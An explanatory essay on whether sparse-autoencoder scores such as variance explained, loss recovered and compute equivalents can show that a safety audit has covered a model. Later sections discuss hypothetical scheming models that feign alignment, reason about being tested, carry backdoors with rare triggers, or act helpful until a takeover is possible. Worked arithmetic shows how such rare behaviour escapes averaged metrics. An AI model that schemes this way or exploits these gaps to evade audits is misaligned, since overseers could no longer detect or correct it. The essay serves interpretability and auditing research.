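# Whether variance explained or loss recovered measures the coverage a safety audit needs

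## What the scores measure and what an audit asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, based on the numbers inside it. Its explanations are incomplete, so researchers publish scores for how much of a network an explanation accounts for. Two especially common scores are variance explained, which compares the network's internal numbers with a simplified copy of them, and loss recovered, which measures how well the network still works when it runs on the copy.

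In a safety audit, auditors investigate whether a model has dangerous behaviors or aims. An auditor who relies on an interpretation of the model needs to know whether the part of the model it leaves out could contain something dangerous. But researchers devised variance explained and loss recovered to compare interpretation methods.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It processes the text through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, this list has 3,584 entries. Researchers often study the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to.

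Single entries in the list rarely have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than the list has entries, so it spreads each concept across many entries. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations. They take each feature to stand for one property, such as "this text is in French", and model an activation as a sum of a few features, each present at some strength.

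A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that looks for those directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results up:

rebuilt activation = constant + (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

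Training pushes the rebuilt activation toward the original while keeping the number of active features low, with a penalty or a hard cap. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on Qwen's 3,584-number activations, with 32,768 features and an average of 128 active per token. With so few active at once, the rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original, and the difference between them is the reconstruction error.

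The ideal way to grade an SAE would be to compare its features with the model's real ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, points out that nobody has a list of the real ones. As proxies, researchers measure how few features the SAE uses and how faithfully it reconstructs the model's activations. Variance explained and loss recovered are both measures of faithfulness.

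### Variance explained

To compute variance explained, take one token's activation *x* and its rebuilt version *x̂*, subtract one from the other, square every entry and add up the squares. Average that sum over many tokens. Then divide by the figure that a lazy guess would get, the guess being the average activation *x̄*, the same for every token:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

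The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared entries. A perfect copy scores 100%, and an SAE that does no better than the baseline guess scores 0%. Some papers report the fraction itself, calling it "fraction of variance unexplained" or "normalized loss", where lower is better.

The scores are averaged over ordinary text. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens, from the same distribution as the SAEs' training text, which was general pretraining data. It excluded only the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a sequence. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) kept this procedure for the next generation of models. Every remaining token has the same weight in the average, regardless of what the model is doing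 at that point.

Squared error also gives more weight to tokens with large activations, because their errors tend to be larger. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed this effect by rescaling every activation to length one before measuring anything. This is sensible, but it makes their figure a different quantity from one computed on raw activations.

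The denominator varies too. Der and colleagues divide by the mean of ‖x‖², without first subtracting the average activation. Suppose the mean of ‖x‖² is 100, of which 80 comes from the average activation and 20 from the variation around it, and the mean squared error is 4. The same SAE on the same text then leaves 4% unexplained if we divide by 100, but 20% if we divide by 20. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) uses the variance of the error as the numerator, so an error that was the same on every token would not lower the score.

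Even with one agreed formula for variance explained, the denominator is the variance of the model's activations, which differs between models. A 2026 research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, reports on SAEs trained on the middle layers of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with eight active features per token. Variance explained was 0.807 for the smaller model and 0.961 for the larger, yet squared error per token was also higher in the larger model, at 161.3 compared with 43.7. The score rose because the larger model's activations vary about eighteen times as much, which made the denominator larger. Running the larger model on its rebuilt activations raised its average prediction loss by 76.5%. The effect of the denominator applies to any SAE, but the 76.5% is no guide to what good SAEs do, because these were lightly trained and the log records that more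 training shrank the damage considerably.

More generally, variance explained and loss recovered can disagree because the effect of an error on the loss depends on its direction as well as its size. For a small error, the change in the model's loss is roughly the sum of each entry of the error multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to that entry. An error in a direction to which later layers are insensitive barely changes the loss, however large it is, while a slight error in a sensitive direction can change it a lot. Variance explained counts only the size of the error, which is the argument for measuring the effect on the model's output.

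### Loss recovered

Researchers measure loss recovered by splicing. They run the model up to the layer in question, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on it. They then compare the predictions with those of the unmodified model.

The usual measure of a model's predictions is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens in the test text. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token, and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%.

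The simplest score is the plain increase in loss, also known as delta loss:

increase in loss = spliced loss − intact loss

The increase in loss is measured only against the intact model. Lieberum and colleagues made it their primary measure, but the number is hard to interpret on its own because it is unclear whether an increase of, say, 0.2 is large.

Loss recovered is meant to address that by adding a floor. As *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes, it requires three runs of the model over the same text: one with the model intact, one with the activations at a chosen point replaced by the rebuilt ones, and one with them replaced by zeros, which sets the floor.

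loss recovered = (zeroed loss − spliced loss) / (zeroed loss − intact loss)

An SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Some papers write the formula as one minus the remaining damage divided by the total damage, which gives the same number. The score is averaged over test text in the same way as variance explained. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, tests on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that were not used to train the SAE. They come from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

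If the intact loss is 2.0, the zeroed loss is 12.0 and the spliced loss is 2.2, then zeroing raises the loss by 10.0 and splicing raises it by 0.2. The SAE has recovered 9.8 of the 10.0 increase, or 98%.

This score can make an SAE look better than it is because the zeroed model, which sets the bottom of the scale, is so poor. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8, which is better than the zeroed model's 12.0. Zeroing the residual stream gives the later layers input unlike anything they met in training, and they make confident but wrong predictions. An SAE that reduced the model to blind guessing would therefore score about 12%, and one that raised the loss by 1.0, a serious loss of ability, would score 90%. Gao and colleagues themselves note that zeroing does so much harm that even a very poor explanation can score high. Their largest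 SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% by this measure, though the spliced model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

Another floor gives another figure. One alternative to zeros is to fill in the average activation, and another is to fill in activations from some unrelated text. The table keeps the intact loss at 2.0 and the spliced loss at 2.2, and changes only the loss of the damaged model:

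| Loss of the damaged model | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 12.0 | 98% |
| 7.0 | 96% |
| 4.0 | 90% |
| 2.5 | 60% |

The case in the last row is plausible. Each layer's sub-layers add to the residual stream, and removing one often does limited harm because, as Lieberum and colleagues explain, its output is typically a small fraction of the total. So an SAE on a sub-layer can do exactly as much damage as an SAE on the residual stream and get a far lower score. The same problem occurs in work on circuits, the small sub-networks that carry out one task. Suppose part of a network always has the same non-zero output on the task, and a proposed circuit leaves that part out. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* notes that setting that output to zero is likely to make the circuit look very bad, while replacing it with the part's output on another input will make the circuit look very good.

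High floors also compress the scores into a narrow range. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists SAEs that all recover between 0.979 and 0.997 of the loss. Their average number of active features ranges from about 80 to more than 1,900, and their scores on an automated test of whether the features make sense to a reader range from 0.648 to 0.844. If the floor were the same for both, an SAE that recovers 0.979 would leave seven times as much loss unrecovered as one that recovers 0.997.

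Scores with similar names can also have different formulas. The research log on the Pythia models reports a score called CE_rec (CE stands for cross-entropy), which is easily mistaken for loss recovered. It is one minus the increase in loss divided by the intact loss, and doesn't use a damaged model. In the worked example, CE_rec is 1 − 0.2/2.0, or 90%, while the standard formula gives 98%. The log's author warns readers not to compare figures across papers without converting them. An auditor who finds "98% recovered" in one report and "90%" in another can't tell which SAE is better without knowing the formula, the floor, the place in the network and the text used for each score. The auditor could calculate either score from the three raw losses.

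A related score uses the same floor but replaces cross-entropy with KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes both versions. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so a splice that improves some predictions and worsens others can leave the average unchanged. KL divergence compares all the probabilities from the spliced model with those from the intact model at each token, and any difference adds to the score. It is therefore the stricter test of whether the spliced model still behaves like the original, although it is still an average over ordinary text.

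### How attribution graphs score themselves

Variance explained and loss recovered measure the quality of a copy of the activations at one point in the network. An attribution graph is more ambitious because it maps the steps by which a model arrived at one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the version now in common use.

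The building block is a transcoder, which is related to the SAE. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the activation at each token separately. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder produces a replacement model whose inner steps consist of features that a person can try to read.

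The replacement model's errors compound from layer to layer, so the researchers patch it for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns (the record of which tokens drew information from which others) as they were in the original run. The patched model reproduces the original output perfectly, but only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. The match is perfect because the corrections supply whatever the transcoders missed, so it is not evidence of understanding.

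Those pasted-in corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. Each arrow between nodes has a number showing how strongly one affects the other. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere", and nobody can tell what they represent.

To score a graph, the researchers first drop the signs of the arrows and rescale them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. Call the resulting table of numbers *A*. An entry of *A* is the direct influence of one node on another, an entry of *A*² is the influence by way of one intermediate node, and so on, so that the total influence along all paths is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which has a simple closed form. Two scores follow from it:

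- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the tokens of the prompt through features, without starting at an error node.
- The completeness score considers each node in turn, asks what share of its direct input comes from something other than error nodes, and averages those shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

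Suppose a graph's output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and that feature gets half its input from a prompt token and half from a second error node. The replacement score is 45%, because only 0.9 × 0.5 of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The output's share is 90% with weight 1, and the feature's is 50% with weight 0.9, so the average is 71%. Completeness gives partial credit to a path that passes through a feature before ending at an error node, while the replacement score counts only paths that reach the prompt. Published graphs usually score higher on completeness than on replacement.

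Comparing these scores takes the same care as comparing loss recovered. Researchers prune graphs to make them legible, and when Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. The website Neuronpedia offers versions of the scores for hand-picked parts of a graph. According to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these versions count only the features that the user has sorted into groups as explained. No version covers the frozen attention patterns, so a graph could reach 100% on both measures without explaining why the model attended to one token and not another.

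Unlike loss recovered, which is an average, these scores are calculated for a single prompt. A low score is therefore a warning about the specific case under study, but only if someone has thought to test that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

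### Finding and ruling out

An auditor may be trying to do either of two things, and they make very different demands on an interpretation.

One aim of an audit is to find a dangerous behavior. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model writes flawed code for certain customers, and finds a feature that is active only in those conversations. The auditor can strengthen or suppress the feature, check whether the flaws appear and disappear, and then write prompts that produce them without using any interpretability tools. If the prompts work, the finding is valid whether the SAE explained 60% of the variance or 95%. Poor coverage makes the auditor less likely to discover the behavior in the first place, because the relevant feature may be missing from the SAE.

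The auditor's other aim is to rule out a dangerous behavior, which means claiming that the model will not show it on any input it could plausibly meet, including inputs nobody has tried. That claim covers the unexplained remainder as well as the explained part, and it extends to text unlike the test text. Ameisen and colleagues concede that a transcoder with zero error on its training text might still have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's own, and so go badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Even a score of 100% would therefore not be enough to rule the behavior out.

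Audits in practice often mix the two, since it is easy to conclude from a search that finds nothing that there was nothing to find. How justified that conclusion is depends on how likely the search was to find the behavior if it was there. The formulas above don't include that probability, and it might track the quantities in them closely or hardly at all. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and they list as an open problem how to measure what SAEs miss "and how much this matters in practice".

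For each score, we therefore need to know whether a higher value makes an auditor more likely to find a dangerous behavior that exists and, separately, whether any value is high enough for an auditor to report that none exists.

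## The view that a high enough fraction explained is the right test

Some AI safety researchers think an auditor could learn something important from an overall score, but only if the bar is far higher than interpretability researchers usually set. ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated this idea in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubted that the field was close to being useful. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the field, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, moderated.

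### Why the last few percent matter

Shlegeris started from how little loss separates a weak model from a strong one. GPT-2 small writes grammatical text that soon becomes incoherent, while GPT-4 can write working software. Yet on a scale that runs from a model with its activations replaced by their averages up to GPT-4, GPT-2 small is most of the way to the top. Most of the loss that a model can avoid comes from easy things such as grammar and common phrases, which GPT-2 small had learned. *Dmitry's Koan*, a forum post, makes the same point with a simpler predictor, the n-gram model, which only counts how often short sequences of words occur. It recovers most of the loss, though its loss is worse than that of GPT-1 or even a much smaller transformer.

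An explanation could therefore recover 90% of GPT-4's loss and cover only what GPT-2 can do. Auditors worry about abilities such as planning and deception, which weak models like GPT-2 lack or perform poorly, so the relevant machinery could all be in the last few percent. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation recovering less than about 98% reduces GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On that scale, 0% is the loss of a model that predicts each token only from how common it is, or from how often it follows the previous token. He put the threshold for large models at about 99%, but called this napkin math and said he should double-check the numbers.

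Greenblatt allowed that an explanation scoring 90% might include some of what makes GPT-4 special. But the score couldn't show that it did, because an explanation containing only what GPT-3.5 had learned would score just as high. Above the threshold, the explained part must contain something GPT-3.5 lacked, because it predicts text better than GPT-3.5 does.

Nanda suggested scoring explanations by how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 they account for. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the old score, and we would still have to decide how high is high enough. That's true, but the rescaled number is much easier to interpret, because 0% would mean "no better than GPT-2" rather than "no better than a broken network".

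### Converting loss into compute

Greenblatt preferred to convert the explanation's loss into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, using the curve that relates the two. The result is a compute equivalent, the share of the original training compute that would produce a model as good as the spliced one.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that for some family of models

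loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × (compute share)^(−0.15)

where the compute share is 1 for the full model, which therefore has a loss of 2.0. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Doubling the compute cuts the rest by about 10%. Now splice in the SAE from the earlier worked example, which raised the loss to 2.2 and so recovered 98%. To find the compute equivalent, set the right-hand side to 2.2, which means that 0.3 × (compute share)^(−0.15) has to equal 0.5. The compute share is then (0.5/0.3)^(−1/0.15), or about 3%.

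| Spliced loss | Loss recovered (floor 12.0) | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 90% | 0.006% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 3% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 15% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 36% |
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 80% |

An auditor who wanted the explanation to be worth 90% of the training compute would need it to recover about 99.95% of the loss. These figures depend heavily on the curve. With an exponent of −0.3, a spliced loss of 2.2 would be worth 18% of the compute instead of 3%. They also depend on the floor. With a floor of 7.0, recovering 98% means a spliced loss of 2.1, which is worth 15% of the compute. So "98%" or "99%" isn't a definite threshold until someone has stated the floor and the curve. A threshold in compute still needs the curve, but it doesn't need the floor.

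Gao and colleagues proposed compute equivalents in 2024 as a more natural measure than loss recovered. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. The 10% they reported for it measures the effect of replacing only that layer. The figure also includes the contribution of all 16 million features, whether or not anyone can say what they stand for. Greenblatt's threshold was for explanations that a human can understand, and by that standard the figure would probably be even lower.

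Few researchers have followed their example. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and scores them by the increase in loss and the variance explained, without converting either into compute. One obstacle is that the conversion requires enough smaller models from the same family, or copies saved during training, to draw the curve accurately. A developer usually has these, but an outside auditor may not.

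Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, could find no other work besides that of Gao and colleagues that reported the figure. They had trained their own model, a small one with 67 million parameters, so they could look up how far through its training it had been when it last had a given loss. Their method takes apart the network's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) and not its activations. It splits them into roughly 10,000 working pieces, of which about 205 matter for any one token. The intact model had a loss of 2.71, and the result depended on which pieces they left switched on:

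- With every piece on, the loss was 2.72, worth 82% of the training compute.
- When they turned down the unneeded pieces by random amounts, the loss was 2.84, worth 27%.
- With only the pieces that the method marked as needed to any degree, it was 2.94, worth 12%.
- With a stricter cut-off for "needed", it was 3.02, worth 8%.

The 82% mostly shows that the pieces add up to something close to the original weights. The 12% is closer to what an SAE's score measures, since it comes from running the model on a small selection of pieces for each token. If the baseline were random guessing among the model's 50,277 possible tokens, the same loss of 2.94 would count as 97% recovered. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their figures compare well with the 10% for GPT-4, given that they replaced a whole model and not one layer. They add that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute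 about equally efficiently. The two conversion methods also differ. A half-finished training run tends to have a higher loss than a model whose training was planned for half the compute, so using a model's own training history probably gives a higher figure.

A rougher conversion works with any family of models that have published losses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the loss of nine open models with and without an SAE. Two of them, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-1.4B, were trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller one took about a fifth of the compute. Splicing an SAE into the larger model raised its loss from 2.967 to 3.205, slightly above the intact smaller model's 3.190. The larger model therefore lost its whole advantage and slightly more, which puts its SAE below zero on the kind of score Nanda had suggested. Gemma-2-9B did better. Its loss rose from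 2.884 to 2.965, while the intact Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 3.107, so the larger model kept about 64% of its advantage.

Compute equivalents also have a weakness when researchers replace only a minor part of the network. If removing an attention sub-layer would do little harm, then any SAE for that sub-layer will leave the model with most of its compute equivalent, even if the SAE explains almost nothing. Researchers can correct for this by also calculating the compute equivalent with the part removed and measuring how much of the difference the SAE recovers, although this brings back a floor, if a less misleading one.

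### How much of one attention head anyone could explain

The scores discussed so far give credit for features that nobody has described. The dialogue also covered two cases in which researchers described what part of a network does, then measured how much of that part's effect the description explains. Both parts are attention heads, which run in parallel within an attention layer.

An induction head continues patterns that have occurred before. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the latest word is "Harry", the head raises the probability of "Potter". Nanda saw these heads as evidence that networks have structure we can understand, since researchers had found them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Shlegeris answered that there are no induction heads, if the term means heads that induction explains well. Nanda asked how replacing such a head with a few lines of code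 that do strict induction would compare with fixing the head's output at its average. Shlegeris guessed that the code would recover 10 to 20% of the loss.

Greenblatt thought that was about right, based on Redwood's experiments on small models. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the method. The researchers wrote down which parts of the computation their explanation treated as unimportant, replaced the activations in those parts with activations from a different text, and measured how much of the loss was recovered. If the explanation is right, the swap should not make the model perform worse. Part of the shortfall has a known cause, since Nanda listed several things that induction heads do besides strict induction, such as matching longer stretches of text and handling words split into several tokens.

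Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that does copy suppression: when the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, the head lowers that word's probability. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing restricted the head to this one job and found that it kept 77% of its effect on the loss over ordinary text. When they also used their own account of copy suppression to determine which words the head attends to, the figure fell to between 30 and 40%. In the 77% version, the original network still determined this, although the explanation was supposed to describe it.

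Nanda recalled that they had also looked at random samples from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, and found almost nothing except variants of copy suppression. That is decent evidence about the head's main function. But Shlegeris still didn't consider 30 to 40% a complete explanation, and thought the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

Greenblatt explained why the part such an explanation misses might matter so much. Suppose a model has many neurons that are active on French text. They can't all be doing the same thing, so each probably does something more specific, and "active on French text" leaves out whatever makes that neuron useful. Subtracting the explanation's prediction from the neuron's real activity would therefore leave a lot of information.

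### Damage from the swap, and gaps in a few places

Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic about mechanistic interpretability if it needed to explain 99%. He expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in messy ways, and thought reaching 99% would be wild.

He also questioned whether all the lost performance reflects missing understanding. Any replacement pushes the network into states that never occurred in training. For example, most language models rescale their activations at each layer according to the activations' overall size, so a replacement of the wrong size distorts everything that follows. One attention head may also partly cancel another, and then replacing either one lowers performance for reasons that have little to do with its main function. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the replacement when the explanation might be wrong in some important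 way. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half contained a different algorithm.

Greenblatt suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which should repair damage from clumsy replacement. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) applies a version of this idea by making small adjustments to a language model so that it works better with an SAE's reconstructions. If performance recovers, that would show the damage was repairable, but it wouldn't fully settle the argument, because the adjusted weights might have learned to supply what the SAE left out.

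Some newer evidence supports Nanda's objection. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tests a variant that routes the most dominant direction in the activations around the SAE and adds it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B this cut the increase in loss by 44%, which suggests that much of the increase came from mishandling one direction rather than from thousands of missing features. In the other eight models the reduction was between 0.6% and 10.6%. So the objection can matter a great deal for a particular model, but this kind of error doesn't account for most of the lost performance in general.

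Nanda also objected that much of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. He cited research in which larger models differed from smaller ones mainly by having more tokens with almost no loss, though he noted that these models were much smaller than GPT-3.5. In a comment on the dialogue, Conmy added that dangerous abilities might appear abruptly from one generation of models to the next. A spliced model could then have a loss as bad as its predecessor's and still have an ability that the predecessor lacked.

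The natural reply is to measure performance on tasks where a stronger model does much better than a weaker one. Suppose GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. If GPT-4 still solved 40% with an explanation in place of its original machinery, the explanation would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks, and it could show this without reaching 99% on any measure. Greenblatt and Shlegeris both liked this test and expected interpretability researchers to fail it. Solving a programming problem takes many correct steps in a row, and Greenblatt thought that keeping 80% of that ability would be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text.

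I would add only that Nanda's point makes the overall threshold less reliable in both directions.

If the dangerous abilities are concentrated in a few places, an explanation with an overall score of 90% could cover all of them, while one with a score of 99% could miss them all.

The commenters also disagreed about whether anyone could reach the threshold. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, wrote that existing methods reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model, which makes the explanation hardly simpler than the model itself. He suspected that networks really are that messy. John Wentworth thought the methods were just primitive, and that researchers should keep working on the unexplained remainder until they reach 99%.

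Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate finding a danger from ruling one out. Nanda claimed that understanding only the gist of how a model does something can be useful. But he thought the bar would be more like 99.9% for the plan of listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive, and he was pessimistic about reaching it.

### What an explanation of 99.9% would include

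Supporters of a demanding threshold also claim, more hopefully, that meeting it could expose a scheming model, which pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. On the usual accounts, such a model would often have to think about whether it is being tested, for example, or what a well-behaved model would do next. If that reasoning happens on a reasonably large share of inputs, anyone who had explained 99.9% of the loss in human terms would probably have found the mechanism behind it.

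The words "in human terms" are essential. "The model acts as a helpful assistant" would predict nearly everything a patient schemer writes without explaining why the schemer writes it. The explanation has to describe the steps inside the network, and researchers have to check that the network takes those steps, for instance by swapping activations as Redwood did. A spliced SAE with millions of unlabeled features wouldn't qualify, however high its score.

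Even then, the crucial part might be in the last 0.1%, or someone might have planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular cue triggers. In the worked example, zeroing the activations raises the loss by 10, so a score of 99.9% allows an average error of 0.01 per token. That average could come from an error of 10 on one token in every thousand, which would be total failure on those tokens. The claim is therefore fairly convincing for a model that schemes all the time, but weak for one that schemes only in response to a rare cue.

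Greenblatt himself didn't think a perfect score would rule out scheming. Someone could translate an entire network into a huge program in which each line is understandable on its own, and still fail to predict that the lines together amount to scheming. He thought mechanistic interpretability, even if it went well, was unlikely to shift his odds against deception by more than a factor of ten. A shift of that size would lower an auditor's 10% suspicion that a model was scheming to about 1%. Shlegeris doubted that there was a single threshold, and thought it more useful to know how strongly each level of coverage supports the conclusion that the model is safe.

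## The view that no average can rule out dangerous behavior

Vojta Kovarik, a mathematician and game theorist who works on AI alignment, argued that even a perfect score on ordinary data does not guarantee safety. He made the argument in a note on a page he opened on the LessWrong forum in February 2024.

### A helpful assistant with one exception

Suppose a superintelligent system acts exactly like a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. The explanation "it behaves as a helpful assistant" correctly predicts what the system does on ordinary text, so it accounts for 100% of the loss, but the people who deploy the system still die. Kovarik wrote that to detect misalignment, the score would have to cover the inputs that matter, and nobody can tell which ones those are. Only a score of 100% on all possible inputs would be enough.

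He allowed one exception, which is to run the explanation instead of the system. With an SAE, that would mean deploying the spliced model, which would lack any dangerous behavior that the SAE failed to copy. But splicing in current SAEs greatly reduces a large model's ability. The layers after the splice would also be unchanged, so a dangerous behavior that arises there could survive.

One commenter replied that nobody expects loss recovered to reveal directly whether a system will kill them. The commenter argued that researchers hope to understand the model's internals, and that a model like Kovarik's would need some part that checks whether it can take over the world. That is a good reason to study mechanisms, but a high score is not evidence that researchers have found this particular one. On ordinary text the check always comes out negative, so a feature for "takeover is possible" would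 have a strength of zero on every test token. Leaving it out of an SAE would not change the score.

The commenter also mentioned mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require anyone to understand the internals. AXRP (2023), an AI safety research podcast, introduces it in an interview with the researcher Mark Xu as a search for strange events inside a network that might warn of treachery. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras, and ARC wants to tell these cases apart. A detector would start from an explanation of the normal case and raise an alarm when that explanation stops accounting for the output.

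A high score on ordinary data would help with this, because a sudden failure stands out more when the explanation normally leaves little unexplained. But the detectors are unreliable so far. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that they worked very well on some tasks but not on others. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that the group's new mechanistic methods did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only the activations.

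Another reply defended the score as a measure of progress, on the grounds that anyone who explains a high fraction of the loss in terms a human can follow must have done something impressive, at least on tasks for which nobody could write the algorithm by hand. On a task like sorting numbers, people already know working algorithms, so they could match the network's outputs without learning anything about the network. For such tasks, they would also need to check the network's internal steps, using a method such as causal scrubbing.

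Kovarik agreed. He had written that the percentage of loss explained isn't a good interpretability metric, and he changed this to say that it isn't enough to get guarantees. He accepted it as a way to track intellectual progress, but still warned that explaining 100% of the loss doesn't mean anyone understands what is going on inside the model.

### How little a rare behavior costs

Kovarik's example involves a superintelligence, but the same problem affects any average. Suppose a model does something unusual on a fraction *p* of the test tokens, and an explanation misses it completely, which raises the loss by *d* on each of those tokens. The average loss rises by *p* × *d*. Loss recovered divides that by the range *R* between the zeroed loss and the intact loss:

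drop in loss recovered = *p* × *d* / *R*

Let *p* be one in a million and *R* be 10, as in the earlier example. Let *d* be 5, which means the spliced model gives the right token a probability about 150 times too low. The score then drops by 0.00005 percentage points, so an otherwise perfect explanation scores 99.99995% while missing the behavior entirely.

Real scores are lower and leave room for much more common behaviors. With the same *d* and *R*, this is how common a missed behavior could be if it were the only thing wrong with the explanation:

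| Loss recovered | Average rise in loss | Share of tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 1 in 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1 in 500 |
| 99.99995% | 0.000005 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A trigger that appears once in a million tokens would still appear about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion tokens daily.

Such a small drop would also be very hard to notice. Gemma Scope's test set of 2.1 million tokens would contain about two affected tokens on average and, if they occurred independently, would have a 12% chance of containing none. A test set of 128,000 tokens, the size that *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used, would have an 88% chance of containing none. Sampling noise could also hide the drop. If the rise in loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 2.1 million tokens has a standard error of about 0.00035, which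 is seventy times what the missed behavior adds.

The calculation understates the problem with loss recovered, because missing a dangerous behavior can improve the score. The loss depends on how well a model predicts the real next token, and people wrote most of the test text. Suppose a certain phrase makes a model write malicious code, and the phrase appears in a document that continues harmlessly. The intact model assigns high probability to malicious code, so it predicts the real continuation badly. A spliced model that has lost the behavior predicts the continuation better, so its loss is lower. KL divergence avoids this problem because it compares the spliced model with the intact one.

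The arithmetic for variance explained is similar. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, always at strength *a*, and its direction is perpendicular to everything else in the activation. An SAE that lacks the feature makes an extra squared error of *a*² on those tokens. Its constant can absorb the feature's average contribution, which makes the error very slightly smaller. If *V* is the total variance of the activations, then

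drop in variance explained = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *a*² / *V*

If *a*² equals *V*, the feature moves the activation about as far as everything else combined typically does. If the feature fires on one token in a million, an SAE without it can explain 99.9999% of the variance. If *a*² is a tenth of *V*, that rises to 99.99999%.

SAE training minimizes the same average error, so it favors common features over rare ones. A weak feature whose *a*² is a thousandth of *V*, active on one token in a hundred, adds ten times as much to variance explained as the strong feature active on one token in a million.

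The result also depends on the formula. A researcher who posts as StefanHex warns that people define the unexplained fraction in two ways. Some divide the average error by the variance of the data, as above, while others divide each token's error by that token's squared distance from the average activation and then average the ratios. Suppose an SAE misses a rare feature with an *a*² of 10*V*. The score drops by about 10*p* under the usual formula, but by only about 0.9*p* if we average the ratios, because the feature also raises the denominator to about 11*V* on the tokens where it is active. Missing a feature can't lower that second version of the score by much more than *p*, however strong the feature is.

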